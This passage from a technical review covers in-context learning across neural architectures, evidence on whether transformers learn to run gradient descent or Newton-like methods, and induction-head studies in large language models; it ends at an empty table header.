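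An average over settings also has a weakness as a measure of predisposition. An architecture that learns in context only within a narrow range of learning rates will look less predisposed than one that is easy to tune, even if both behave the same way when tuned well. The best runs may better predict what developers will get in practice, because developers tune their models.

### When only the context has the answer

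Lee and colleagues also used tasks that a network can't memorise. In associative recall, each sequence pairs symbols at random, and the network must give the partner of a symbol that appeared earlier in the sequence. After "a 1 b 3 c 2 b", for example, the answer is 3. In linear regression, each sequence has its own random linear function, and the network predicts the output for a new input. Training sequences had up to 31 examples before the last prediction.

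All thirteen architectures learned in context on the easiest versions of the tasks, so this capacity isn't unique to attention. Differences appeared as the tasks got harder. The table compares six architectures after 31 examples, using the best run except in the column marked as an average.

| Architecture | Recall, 20 symbols | Recall, 40 symbols | Recall, 40 symbols (average run) | Regression error, 5 dimensions | Regression error, 20 dimensions |
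|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100% | 80% | 80% | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| RetNet | 99% | 79% | 80% | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| S4 | 98% | 64% | 48% | 0.05 | 5.23 |
| LSTM | 99% | 74% | 16% | 0.00 | 4.39 |
| GRU | 99% | 71% | 24% | 0.00 | 4.94 |
| Plain recurrent network | 98% | 40% | 11% | 0.02 | 8.08 |

With 40 symbols, 80% is probably close to the highest possible accuracy, because the queried symbol sometimes hasn't appeared yet. For regression, a network that ignored the examples would have an error of about 5 in five dimensions and about 20 in twenty dimensions.

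The best LSTM came close to the transformer on recall, but the average LSTM did much worse. With the Llama 2 transformer design, the average run did as well as the best one. Much of the transformer's advantage over older recurrent networks therefore seems to be that training reliably finds the solution. Training was also reliable for RetNet and Mamba on recall, although neither keeps every earlier token available.

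The two transformers again differed on a third task, sorting points into clusters. With eight clusters and 31 examples, the Llama 2 design averaged 52% accuracy, the GPT-2 design 24%, and Mamba 54%. Random guessing gives 12.5%.

Transformers did worse than some recurrent networks on sequences longer than those they were trained on. On 20-symbol recall, the best Llama 2 run's accuracy fell from 100% after 31 examples to 83% after 63 and 5% after 1,023, while the best LSTM stayed at 99% or above. On regression in 20 dimensions, the best GPT-2 run had an error of about 56 after 63 examples, nearly three times the error it would have had by ignoring the examples. Kirsch and colleagues' definition requires a learner to improve with more examples, so by that definition these transformers were learners only up to about the length they were trained on.

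A transformer that marked positions with a fixed pattern of sine waves still reached 100% on 40-symbol recall after 1,023 examples in its best run, so attention did not cause the decline, at least on recall. None of the ways of representing position that were tested kept regression accurate at that length, although leaving positions out altogether made the decline smaller.

### How much memory a task needs

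A recurrent network has to fit everything it will need later into a memory of fixed size. Whether this is a handicap depends on how much the examples can be compressed.

Linear regression compresses very well. Written as sums over the $n$ examples $(x_j, y_j)$, the ridge regression estimate is

$$\hat w=\Big(\sum_{j=1}^n x_jx_j^\top+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}\sum_{j=1}^n y_j x_j ,$$

where $\lambda$ reflects the amount of noise. A network can add each new example to the two sums and then forget it. In $d$ dimensions, the first sum is a symmetric matrix with $d(d+1)/2$ distinct entries and the second is a vector with $d$ entries. In eight dimensions, this comes to 36 plus 8, or 44 numbers, whether the context has ten examples or ten thousand.

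Random pairs that must be recalled exactly can't be compressed like this, so a recurrent network needs more memory for each new pair, while a transformer's memory grows with the text.

This explains several seemingly contradictory results. LSTMs matched the best possible predictor on coin tosses and two-armed bandits, where a few counts are enough. Xie and colleagues found in 2021 that LSTMs could also learn in context on synthetic text generated by hidden Markov models, in which each token depends on an unseen state that changes from step to step. A predictor for such text needs only a running probability for each state of each possible model, and that summary doesn't grow as the text gets longer. (The introduction to Lee and colleagues' paper mistakenly swaps this finding with the failure of LSTMs on images.) Gonon and colleagues' match-and-copy task, by contrast, required retrieving one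 vector exactly from among many, and designs without attention did much worse.

Kirsch and colleagues had already concluded that the size of the state a learned learning algorithm can access when making a prediction limits its performance, rather than the number of parameters, as in ordinary networks. They trained networks on scrambled versions of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and measured accuracy on new tasks after 99 examples. With ten classes, chance accuracy is about 10%.

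| Test images | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 25.4% | 73.7% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 28.1% | 62.2% |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 18.1% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR10 (colour photographs) | 12.1% | 19.4% |

Memory would matter here because an MNIST image has 784 pixels, so even a crude learner that stored one average image for each of the ten classes would need 7,840 numbers. VSML, an earlier design by Kirsch and Schmidhuber that reuses the same parameters throughout the network, was a better in-context learner than the transformer. It reached 79.0% on MNIST and was slightly ahead on the other three collections too. VSML has stronger built-in assumptions suited to learning, which makes it a counterexample to any claim that transformers are the most natural meta-learners.

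Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, show that in-context learning depends on more than the amount of memory. In their version of linear regression, the response at each step comes from an earlier input, and the network must work out which one. They measure regret, the total extra error over the whole sequence compared with the best possible predictor.

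If the right input is always a fixed number of steps back, state-space models have the advantage. A short convolution retrieves the input and a fixed-size state stores the running estimate. An attention model of any fixed depth needs a context window that grows at least as fast as the square root of the sequence length to match that rate of regret. In an experiment with feedback delayed by 16 steps, the smallest transformer that performed well used 5.2 times as much memory as the smallest Mamba-2 (a newer version of Mamba) that did.

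The result reverses when each input carries one of $R$ keys and the right input is the last one with a matching key. Softmax attention then needs a width that grows only with $\log R$, while the state-space models in the theorem need a state that grows almost in proportion to $R$. In trained models, as the number of keys rose from 8 to 128, the width the transformer needed stayed between 10 and 24, while the width Mamba-2 needed grew rapidly. This fits the prediction from the mathematical results that attention should have the largest advantage when a network must keep many associations apart.

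The transformer's advantage is in width, though, not total memory, since it still stores every token in its window. The advantage also depends on the softmax. Arda and colleagues prove that linear attention can't solve the key-matching version well at any fixed depth, and a trained transformer without the softmax performed far worse than the best predictor. An architecture can therefore store all the relevant tokens and still fail because it can't sharply pick one out.

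### Cases that memory size does not explain

Most recurrent runs on the handwritten characters memorised, even though the task requires keeping track of only a few items. A test sequence contains two characters and two labels, and even a bursty training sequence contains at most four different characters. Images take more memory than symbols, but the best recurrent networks in Lee and colleagues' recall experiment kept track of 20 symbols with at least 98% accuracy.

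RetNet is the clearest exception. It was among the best architectures at both recall and regression, and even its average run matched the transformers on 40-symbol recall. But when memorising was also possible, it learned in context in only 2 of 108 runs. Its results on recall and regression show that it didn't memorise because it was unable to learn from examples.

Speed is a more plausible explanation. In the two successful RetNet runs, in-context learning appeared only after 30,000 steps, about as late as in the recurrent networks. The other architectures that did well on recall and regression developed it on the character task in fewer than 10,000 steps. If in-context learning and memorisation compete to reduce the same errors, as Reddy proposed, a slow in-context learner will usually memorise first and have few errors left to learn from. But Lee and colleagues didn't measure in-weights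 learning, so nobody knows when each architecture finished memorising, and this explanation remains a guess. It also wouldn't explain why RetNet was slow.

The results for the two transformers also don't fit an explanation based on the amount of memory. Both models keep a key and a value for every earlier token, but one learned in context with half as many bursty sequences as the other, and their averages on the cluster task were far apart.

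Even on recall, a simple lack of memory capacity doesn't easily explain why recurrent networks failed. There are $40!$ ways to match 40 symbols with each other, so storing one complete matching takes about 159 bits. One recurrent layer with 64 units, the standard width in these experiments, could in principle hold 1,024 bits at 16 bits per unit. The average recurrent network failed long before it reached that limit. Its difficulty seems to have been learning to write each pair into the shared memory and read it out again without disturbing the others. A transformer doesn't need to learn this, because each token already has its own slot.

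A lack of space fits the regression results somewhat better. The required summary grows from 20 numbers in five dimensions to 65 in ten and 230 in twenty, and the best LSTM's error rose from 0.00 to 0.17 and then 4.39. The error began to rise at about the point where the summary no longer fits into one layer of 64 units. But these networks had several layers, and the wider LSTMs in the search had 128 units in each of four layers, so a lack of space can't fully explain the regression results either.

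An architecture's memory therefore predicts fairly well what it can learn from its context when nothing else will solve the task, but it poorly predicts what the architecture will do when it can also memorise. The preference reading is about the second case.

### The jump on ordinary stories

Lee and colleagues tested whether other networks also go through the phase change that Olsson and colleagues found in transformers. They trained all thirteen architectures, with about 33 million parameters each, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In most of the architectures, the drop in loss between early and late tokens increased abruptly during training, as it does in transformers.

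Most of these architectures have no attention heads, so the jump can't depend on induction heads in the usual sense. Another mechanism may do the same job, but the researchers didn't examine the networks' internals. The result is still evidence that the default reading holds for much more than transformers. Many kinds of sequence model suddenly learn to exploit repetition when the text contains enough of it.

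The architecture did affect how far this went. The transformers and Mamba had the highest in-context learning scores, followed by the other architectures that had done well on recall and regression. More telling is a comparison between the LSTM and DynamicConv, which had similar overall loss but very different in-context learning scores. Two networks can thus predict the same text about equally well while relying on the context to different degrees. (A convolutional network can't see beyond its window, which probably accounts for some of this gap.)

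High scores on this measure didn't guarantee that a model could learn a new task from examples. The researchers gave the trained models short descriptions of events, each followed by whether the character was happy or sad, and then swapped the two labels throughout. Most architectures, including transformers, failed to adapt to the swap. Hyena improved with up to five examples of each kind, but its accuracy with the normal labels declined as examples were added, and the researchers couldn't reconcile the two results. Models this small may be too weak for the test.

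### A bias that comes from the starting weights

Arda and colleagues tested for bias by examining how a network weights past observations when it has to use them, rather than whether it uses its context. They trained a one-layer Llama-type transformer and a one-layer Mamba-2 on two tasks that involve estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. In one task, the best estimate weights all past measurements equally. In the other, the weight should shrink by a constant factor with each step back in time.

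Their theory predicts which task should suit which network. The simplest form of attention does best by averaging evenly over a window of inputs, and the simplest state-space model does best by giving older inputs exponentially less weight. Full transformers and full Mamba models can do either, but the researchers expected each to more easily learn the weighting that works best for its simplest form.

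As predicted, the transformer learned flatter weights on both tasks, while Mamba-2 learned decaying ones. Mamba-2's regret was 1.9 times the transformer's when equal weights were best, and the transformer's was 4.3 times Mamba-2's when decaying weights were best. Twenty random seeds gave the same pattern, which is solid evidence that the two designs have different biases.

Then they changed only the initial weights, so that each network began biased towards the weighting the other tended to use. This largely closed both gaps, so the bias came mostly from the initial weights and hardly at all from what either network could represent.

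It would be worth testing whether the same trick changes whether a network relies on context or memory. If a RetNet or an LSTM with suitable initial weights stopped memorising the handwritten characters, the predispositions that Lee and colleagues measured would come partly from how people usually initialise these networks, which developers can change without altering the architecture.

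## Transformers that learn to run gradient descent

Accuracy on recall or regression shows how well a network learns from its context, but not which algorithm it uses. For regression, some researchers claim that a transformer learns to run gradient descent, the same method developers use to train it, on a small model that it fits to the examples in its context. Such a transformer would be closer to a learned optimiser than an induction head is, because gradient descent lowers a loss.

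### One gradient step as a sum over examples

Gradient descent improves a model in small steps. At each step it calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The step size determines how far they move.

Take a model with a single weight, $y = wx$, and two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4). The task is to predict $y$ when $x = 3$. The loss and its gradient are

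$$L(w)=\tfrac12\sum_i (w x_i-y_i)^2,\qquad \frac{dL}{dw}=\sum_i (w x_i-y_i)\,x_i .$$

At a starting weight of 0, the gradient is $-(2\times1+4\times2)=-10$. With a step size of 0.1, the weight becomes 1.0 and the prediction for $x=3$ is 3.0. The gradient is then −5, so a second step gives a weight of 1.5 and a prediction of 4.5. The line through both examples has a slope of 2, so the exact answer is 6. Each further step halves the remaining error.

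The first step can also be written without the weight. Let $\eta$ be the step size and $x_q$ the query, the input whose label is missing. Then

$$w\,x_q=\Big(\eta\sum_i y_i x_i\Big)x_q=\eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i x_q).$$

The right-hand side is an attention head without the softmax. It multiplies the query by each example's input and uses the products to weight the examples' labels. In the example, that gives $0.1\times(2\times3+4\times6)=3.0$, the same prediction as before. The inputs are the keys, the labels are the values, and the output matrix supplies the step size.

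This is the construction that von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, worked out for inputs and outputs of any dimension. They assume that each token holds an example's input and label together. (Their loss also divides by the number of examples, so the step size in the example would be 0.2.)

A second gradient step requires a second layer, but the model does not store the weight from the first step. The first layer therefore subtracts that weight's predictions from the labels, which changes them from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2. Fitting a fresh weight to these remaining errors is equivalent to improving the old weight on the original labels. The second layer computes the same sum with the new labels and gets $0.1\times(1\times3+2\times6)=1.5$, which brings the total prediction to 4.5. A stack of $K$ such layers takes $K$ gradient steps.

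The construction doesn't work with ordinary attention, because the softmax turns the sum into an average. With the same keys and values, a softmax head would predict about 3.9, and no average of 2 and 4 can reach 6.

### Do trained weights match the construction?

The construction shows only that a transformer can run gradient descent. To test whether training produces this solution, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on regression tasks, each with ten examples in ten dimensions. They generated new tasks at every training step. They then built a second layer from the construction and searched for the step size that gave it the lowest loss over 10,000 tasks.

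On another 10,000 tasks, the two layers made almost identical predictions, which also changed in almost the same way when the query changed. This second match is more informative than equal losses. Each layer's prediction is linear in the query, so its rate of change with the query fully describes the model the layer has fitted to the context.

The researchers also compared the weights themselves, after correcting for scale because the layer computes the same thing if one matrix doubles and another halves. The trained weights visibly matched the constructed ones, and a layer with the average of the two sets had the same loss as either. Both layers got worse in the same way when the inputs were larger than in training. When the researchers applied the trained layer repeatedly, with a damping factor, the loss fell just as it does in gradient descent.

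For a single layer, this evidence is about as strong as it could be, but a theorem makes the result less surprising. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) cites a proof by other researchers that the lowest possible loss on such tasks corresponds to one step of preconditioned gradient descent, in which a fixed matrix rescales the step. Training therefore found the best solution within a narrow family, which explains the result without any special preference for gradient descent.

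Deeper models did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Plain gradient descent is slow when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, because a step size small enough for the wide directions makes little progress in the narrow ones. Each layer had learned to reduce this imbalance as well, by transforming the inputs:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I-\gamma XX^\top)\,x_j ,$$

where the columns of $X$ are the inputs and $\gamma$ is a number to be tuned. Von Oswald and colleagues call the combined method GD++. With a separate step size and $\gamma$ for each layer, ten numbers in all, it matched a five-layer model's predictions almost perfectly. But averaging the weights no longer worked for that model, so the evidence there comes from behaviour alone.

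They also tried the usual format of separate tokens for inputs and labels. A two-layer model learned to merge each input with its label in the first layer and take a gradient step in the second. It matched one step of gradient descent, not two, and took about ten times as long to train. They couldn't train it at all with linear attention in the first layer, because merging the tokens required the softmax, which the gradient construction leaves out.

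### From regression tasks to next-token prediction

In *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers* (revised in 2024), von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that training a transformer specifically to solve regression tasks forces in-context learning instead of letting it emerge. They therefore trained transformers to predict the next element of a sequence, as language models do.

The sequences came from simulated dynamical systems. In the simplest kind, each observation was a vector $s_t$, and the next was $s_{t+1}=W^*s_t$ plus noise, with a new random matrix $W^*$ for each sequence. In harder versions, the network received only part of the system's state, or the state went through a nonlinear function at each step.

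This is a smaller change than it sounds, because every pair of neighbouring observations is an example of the same linear map, so predicting the next observation is still regression. The researchers point out that the network can't reach the lowest loss by memorising, because $W^*$ changes from sequence to sequence. The experiments can therefore show which algorithm a transformer learns when it has to use the context, but they don't test the preference reading.

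The gradient construction needs each input and its target in the same token, but the sequence supplies only one observation per token. The trained transformers solved this in their first layer, which attended to the current and previous positions regardless of content. The researchers checked what this layer passed on using probes, which are linear maps fitted to a network's activations to test whether they contain some quantity. A probe could recover the previous observation almost perfectly. When the network saw only part of the state, so one observation was not enough to predict the next, probes could recover the previous four. Von Oswald and colleagues call this gathering of observations into one token "token binding". A previous-token head performs the same step in an induction circuit.

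They then tested what happens after binding. When given tokens that were already bound, a single linear attention layer learned to take one gradient step almost exactly. In a six-layer linear model, they could replace each head's 3,200 parameters with 16 and lose almost no accuracy. But the resulting formula was too convoluted to recognise as a particular optimiser, so for deeper models they relied on probes.

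The probes were based on a second construction, in which most of the layers gradually compute

$$\Big(S S^\top+\tfrac1\lambda I\Big)^{-1}s_t ,$$

where the columns of $S$ are the earlier inputs and $\lambda$ sets the strength of regularisation. A final layer then takes one gradient step with this rescaled query. In the single-weight example without regularisation, the early layers would divide the query, 3, by the sum of squared inputs, 5. A single step with step size 1 then gives $(2\times1+4\times2)\times0.6=6$, the exact answer.

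Probes recovered the rescaled query more accurately from deeper layers and with longer contexts, as the construction predicts. Probes for the next observation also improved with depth, but this is weaker evidence because almost any network's output is easier to predict from its later layers.

Standard transformers, with softmax attention and feed-forward layers, gave similar results. Their errors closely followed those of the constructed optimiser with as many steps as the transformer had layers. The researchers had tuned the optimiser to perform well, not to imitate the transformer. They also replaced individual softmax layers with linear ones trained to reproduce the same outputs. When the observations had enough dimensions, replacing any layer except the first barely changed the loss. The trained networks had apparently learned to use softmax almost linearly, except for copying.

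An induction head would instead average what followed similar earlier observations. In high dimensions, even the closest earlier observation is rarely close enough, so this method gets worse, while fitting a linear model still works. Matching works better in text, where exact tokens recur. The same architecture therefore seems to learn whichever method works better on its data.

The most persuasive evidence is an error the trained transformers made on ordinary regression problems. Von Oswald and colleagues gave them problems in the form $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ and so on, which they had not been trained on. The transformers briefly got worse before improving with more examples. Token binding explains the early decline because it pairs every token with the one before it, so it also treats the unrelated pair $y_1, x_2$ as an example. A linear model fitted by least squares to the same overlapping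 pairs showed the same early decline. Fine-tuning a separator token to go between the examples considerably improved the transformers' performance.

The researchers also designed a new attention layer, the mesa-layer, which solves the regression problem directly. It computes

$$\hat\Phi_t=\Big(\sum_{j\le t} v_j k_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{j\le t} k_j k_j^\top+\tfrac1\lambda I\Big)^{-1}$$

and applies the result to the query. A model with one softmax layer and one mesa-layer beat standard transformers with seven attention layers. They take this as further support, because deeper standard transformers came closer to its performance. But a direct solver would do well on these tasks whatever algorithm standard transformers used.

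### Architectural bias or a product of the loss?

In the workshop abstract of this work, von Oswald and colleagues proposed an "architectural bias" towards mesa-optimisation to explain their results. In the revised paper, they instead explain in-context learning as "a product of autoregressive loss minimization", meaning the ordinary objective of predicting the next token.

All the models in the paper contain attention layers, so its experiments can't decide between the two explanations.

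The revised explanation fits the experiments better. On the simplest sequences, the best possible predictor fits a regularised linear model to the observations so far, so any network with a low enough loss must approximate it. The researchers still give the architecture a role, saying that training favoured an optimisation algorithm partly because transformers can approximate least squares efficiently. This is a much narrower claim than a general bias towards optimisation. On this view, the loss determines what the network should compute, and the architecture makes some ways of computing it more efficient than others.

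A comparison with an LSTM supports the narrower claim. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, trained an LSTM in the same way as a transformer. As in Lee and colleagues' experiments, the LSTM learned regression from its context, but with much higher error than the transformer. It fitted recent examples better than early ones, much like online gradient descent, which takes one step for each new example and doesn't revisit earlier ones. So a network without attention also came to resemble a gradient method. The architecture affected which algorithm the network learned and how well that algorithm worked.

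### Gradient descent or a faster method?

Fu and colleagues also dispute that trained transformers run gradient descent. They think the transformers' algorithm is closer to Iterative Newton, a second-order method, which means that it uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. For regression, the curvature is the matrix $S=\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$, and the exact solution requires its inverse. Iterative Newton improves an estimate $M$ of that inverse with the rule

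$$M\leftarrow 2M-MSM .$$

In the single-weight example, $S=5$ and the weight is $10M$. If $M$ starts at 0.1, the first prediction is 3.0, the same as after one gradient step. The two methods then proceed as follows.

| Further updates | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 5.25 | 5.63 |
| 3 | 5.63 | 5.98 |
| 4 | 5.81 | 6.00 |

Measured as a fraction of the answer, the remaining error is halved by each gradient step but squared by each Newton update, so two Newton updates reduce it from a half to a quarter to a sixteenth.

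Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model on regression in 20 dimensions with up to 40 examples. They then froze the network and fitted a new output layer at each depth to get a prediction from every layer. For each layer, they looked for the number of Newton updates and the number of gradient steps that gave the most similar errors. Between layers 3 and 9, the matching number of Newton updates rose by about three per layer, while the matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially.

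They then made the problem harder for gradient descent by giving half of the input directions 100 times the variance of the others. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps. The transformer did about as well as 21 Newton updates, the same number as on the easier data. The high-variance directions were different in every sequence, so the network couldn't have stored a fixed correction for them in its weights.

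This rules out plain gradient descent with one step per layer, but von Oswald and colleagues had already concluded that deeper models use a better method, GD++. Each layer transforms the inputs for the next, so the highest power of $S$ in the calculation can triple at each layer. It rises by only one with each step of plain gradient descent and roughly doubles with each update of Iterative Newton, so GD++ isn't obviously too slow to explain the results. Fu and colleagues themselves mention later work by Vladymyrov and colleagues, who found that a variant of gradient descent can mimic Iterative Newton and reach second-order rates.

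The disagreement is partly about what to call the algorithm. Fu and colleagues don't claim that transformers use Iterative Newton specifically, since another fast method, BFGS, showed a similar trend. They prove that a transformer can perform $k$ Newton updates with $k+8$ layers, but that construction performs one update per layer, while they observed three. Their comparison shows how fast the transformer approaches the answer, but many algorithms approach it at a similar speed, and telling them apart would require more evidence from the weights.

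### Can the results extend to language models?

The essay *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, posted on an AI safety forum, criticises both the 2023 paper by von Oswald and colleagues and the claim by Dai and colleagues that GPT models fine-tune themselves on their prompts. It accepts the single-layer result but argues that both papers explain little about how language models learn from examples.

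One objection is that the regression tasks differ from those language models often perform. In the regression experiments, the context contains a complete training set and the question is unambiguous. A language model given a few countries and their capitals has already learned the next capital in training, and it uses the examples mainly to identify what kind of answer is wanted. It is unclear how to write this task recognition as a regression problem. The later work on dynamical systems answers a related objection, that the transformers had been trained explicitly on regression, but its data still consist of vectors related by simple rules. Von Oswald and colleagues say that more work is needed outside such controlled settings.

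The critic also objects to the use of linear attention. After a single gradient step, a linear model's prediction is a linear function of the query, so for any given context it amounts to one matrix multiplication, which a linear layer can easily represent. But the matrix depends on the context, and a linear attention layer could compute it in many ways. Agreement across 10,000 contexts shows that the trained layer computes it the way gradient descent would.

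The essay makes a stronger case about deeper models. Plain gradient descent didn't match them, and the researchers got a match only with GD++, which has extra parameters to tune. The critic asks why single-layer models didn't learn GD++ too, if it is better. GD++ changes the inputs to help the next layer, and a single-layer model has no next layer. The extra parameters are a more serious concern, though ten is few compared with the number of weights in five attention layers. The 2023 paper reports worse agreement for softmax models than for linear ones. Later work that replaced softmax layers with linear ones partly addresses this, but again only on synthetic data.

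### When any attention layer counts as gradient descent

Dai and colleagues avoided artificial tasks by studying GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. Their mathematical argument also starts by removing the softmax. The effect of the demonstrations $x'_i$ on an attention head's output then becomes

$$\Delta W q,\qquad \Delta W=\sum_i (W_V x'_i)(W_K x'_i)^\top ,$$

where $q$ is the head's query. One step of gradient descent on a linear layer changes its weights by a similar sum, in which each input multiplies an error signal. Dai and colleagues treat the values $W_V x'_i$ as if they were these error signals and call them meta-gradients.

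But a real error signal comes from a loss, and they don't identify a loss that these values would lower. The same rewriting works for any linear attention layer, including one with random weights, so describing a trained layer as performing gradient descent adds no information. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, by contrast, the layer takes a gradient step only with particular weight matrices, so researchers can check whether training produced them.

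Dai and colleagues also compared in-context learning with actual fine-tuning on six text classification datasets. To make the fine-tuning resemble attention, they updated only the key and value matrices and went through the same demonstrations once, in the same order. In-context learning also corrected about 86% of the answers that fine-tuning corrected in the smaller model, and 89% in the larger one. However, the smaller model with demonstrations got about 75% of all test examples right on average, so considerable overlap was likely anyway. On SST-2, a sentiment dataset, the smaller model got 92.7% right with demonstrations but only 73.9% after fine-tuning, which is a large difference if the two are versions of the same process.

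They also compared how demonstrations and fine-tuning changed the models' attention outputs. The two sets of changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger one, where 1 would mean the same direction. The changes made by demonstrations had a similarity of about zero to random changes. As the critic points out, random changes usually make a model worse, while demonstrations and fine-tuning both make it better, so their changes may have something in common whatever the mechanism.

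A comparison of attention patterns has a better baseline, the same model before fine-tuning. In the larger model, the average similarity between attention patterns with and without demonstrations rose from 0.36 before fine-tuning to 0.43 after it. On SST-2, where the similarity was highest, it was 0.687 both before and after.

All of this is compatible with gradient descent, but also with many other ways of using examples. Other researchers have since tested pretrained language models more directly.

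### Layers with a learning rule built in

Some designers no longer wait for training to produce an optimiser and build one into the network. DeltaNet, which Schlag and colleagues introduced in 2021, keeps a matrix $W$ as its memory of the context. For each new token, it updates the matrix with the delta rule:

$$W_t=W_{t-1}-\beta_t\,(W_{t-1}k_t-v_t)\,k_t^\top .$$

This is one gradient step on the squared error $\tfrac12\lVert Wk_t-v_t\rVert^2$, with step size $\beta_t$. With the two examples from before and a step size of 0.1, the first example moves the weight from 0 to 0.2. The model then predicts 0.4 for the second example, whose label is 4, so the weight increases by $0.1\times3.6\times2$ to 0.92. The prediction for the query is 2.76. Linear attention gave 3.0 because it computes each example's update from the label without subtracting the current prediction.

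MesaNet, a 2025 language-model design, uses a version of the mesa-layer that is practical to train at scale. This layer solves a regression problem instead of taking a single gradient step. Kimi Linear, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, combines layers based on the delta rule with ordinary attention. Both designs are meant to use less memory than a standard transformer on long texts.

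In *Looped Transformers as Optimizers* (2026), Huang, Jiang and colleagues apply a similar idea to depth. A looped transformer passes its internal state through the same group of layers several times. They treat this state as a set of temporary weights $Y$ and write each pass as a gradient step. If $t$ is the output of the layers, the ordinary loop simply replaces $Y$ with $t$. The same result follows from a gradient step on the objective $-\langle Y,t\rangle$, if one holds $t$ fixed and sets both the step size and the weight decay to 1:

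$$Y_{\text{new}}=(1-1)\,Y-(-t)=t .$$

Nearly any loop fits this equation, because the network produces a new target on every pass. The equation therefore doesn't show that an ordinary looped transformer is minimising anything in particular. Dai and colleagues' argument has the same weakness.

Huang and colleagues use the equation mainly to guide their design. They built a loop called OperLoop, which moves the state by the difference between the target and the current projection of the state, as the delta rule would. They compared it with an ordinary transformer that used the same training computation but had nearly twice as many parameters. OperLoop averaged 25.6% on six mathematics, coding and reasoning tests, against 23.9% for the ordinary model, though it predicted ordinary text slightly less well. Without the delta rule, its average fell to 24.8%. The optimisation view helped them find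 a somewhat better design, but this is not evidence that other transformers had learned the same rule.

A DeltaNet is built to take a gradient step for every token, even before training, when its keys and values are meaningless and the steps are useless. Finding gradient descent in a trained DeltaNet therefore doesn't show which algorithms training tends to discover, because the designers built the rule in. By von Oswald and colleagues' definition, a mesa-optimiser has to be acquired through training, so the built-in rule doesn't qualify. Training still determines what the keys and values represent, and so which problem the rule solves. A network could also learn a separate optimiser besides the built-in one.

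Linear attention lies between these cases, because the model learns the algorithm but the architecture supplies most of the calculation. Each layer already computes a sum of products of keys and values, which is most of a gradient step. Training still has to put the inputs into the keys and the prediction errors into the values, and von Oswald and colleagues showed that it does so on regression tasks.

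## Measurements on large pretrained language models

The transformers that learned regression could do well on their training tasks only by using their context. Large language models learn from prompts after training on ordinary text, so nobody knows in advance which algorithm to look for. They also have feed-forward layers and often a thousand or more heads, which makes it impractical to work out the algorithm from the weights. Most researchers instead look for parts that resemble ones found in small models, disable them and measure what the model can no longer do.

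### Induction heads that translate and classify

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. Six of them were full transformers of increasing size, from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion. All six went through the phase change, and the large ones did so only 1–2% of the way through training.

Some heads in the 13-billion-parameter model passed the usual test for induction heads, which uses a repeated sequence of random tokens, but did more than copy on other text. When the prompt contained the same passage in English, French and German, one head attended to the word in an earlier version whose translation should come next, even where the languages order words differently. The head didn't always directly raise the score of the correct translation, and Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers complete the translation.

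Another head sorted phrases into categories. Each short line in the prompt followed one of four templates, such as a month and then an animal, and ended with a colon and the number of its template. At the colon after "January bird", the head attended mainly to "April fish" rather than "grey bird", which shares a word but follows a different template. On similar problems, it put about 65% of its attention in the right places. A head that ignored the templates would put at most about 25% there.

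The induction circuit could plausibly extend to such cases, because an induction head compares whatever information earlier layers have written to the residual stream. If those layers give an English word and its French equivalent similar vectors, the head can match them just as it matches two copies of one token. But Olsson and colleagues had no way to check this in a model with feed-forward layers. They also chose the heads as examples, and claim only that these examples make a wider role for induction heads plausible.

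They did not ablate heads in any of the six models. They estimate that the computation needed to remove every head in turn grows with the number of parameters to the power 4/3, so the largest model would need about 10,000 times as much as the smallest. Their evidence for large models therefore remained correlational. They consider the case stronger for the phase change than for the end of training, because a model's methods may change while its score stays the same.

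### A score that hardly depends on size

The in-context learning score was about 0.4 nats for all six models and for a two-layer network. Since the loss is a logarithm, this means the probability of the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th.

Some AI safety researchers initially reacted with disbelief, because larger models visibly do more interesting things with their prompts. Perhaps further phase changes were hidden later in training.

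Olsson and colleagues also measured the drop in loss from various earlier tokens to the last token of the context, the 8,192nd, and it still varied little between models. Around the 100th token, small models even improved slightly faster than large ones, probably because the large models had already extracted the easy information from the first few tokens.

The same drop in loss may also be a greater achievement for a large model, as Olsson and colleagues suggest. Suppose a small model's loss falls from 4.0 to 3.6 and a large model's from 2.4 to 2.0. Both drops are 0.4, but the small model's loss fell by 10% and the large model's by 17%, probably on tokens that are harder to predict.

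The score also averages over ordinary text, which rarely contains lists of worked examples. A model could become much better at learning from such lists without noticeably changing its average loss. If so, the constant score is weak evidence about few-shot learning, and researchers need to measure few-shot accuracy directly.

### Removing induction heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, disabled induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked each model's attention heads by how strongly they attended to the right places in a repeated random sequence. They then disabled the top 1% or 3%, replacing each head's output with its average output on unrelated text. One percent is about 10 heads in Llama and 23 in InternLM2. As a control, they disabled the same number of randomly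 chosen heads in the same layers.

Some of their tasks used patterns that the models were unlikely to have been trained on. In the repetition task, a sequence like X H X H is labelled "Foo" and a random sequence "Bar". In the word-pair tasks, the label depends on the categories of two words, for example a fruit followed by an animal. The table gives accuracy in percent. Guessing would score 50% with two classes and 25% with four.

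| Task and number of examples | Model | All heads | Without 1% induction | Without 1% random | Without 3% induction | Without 3% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
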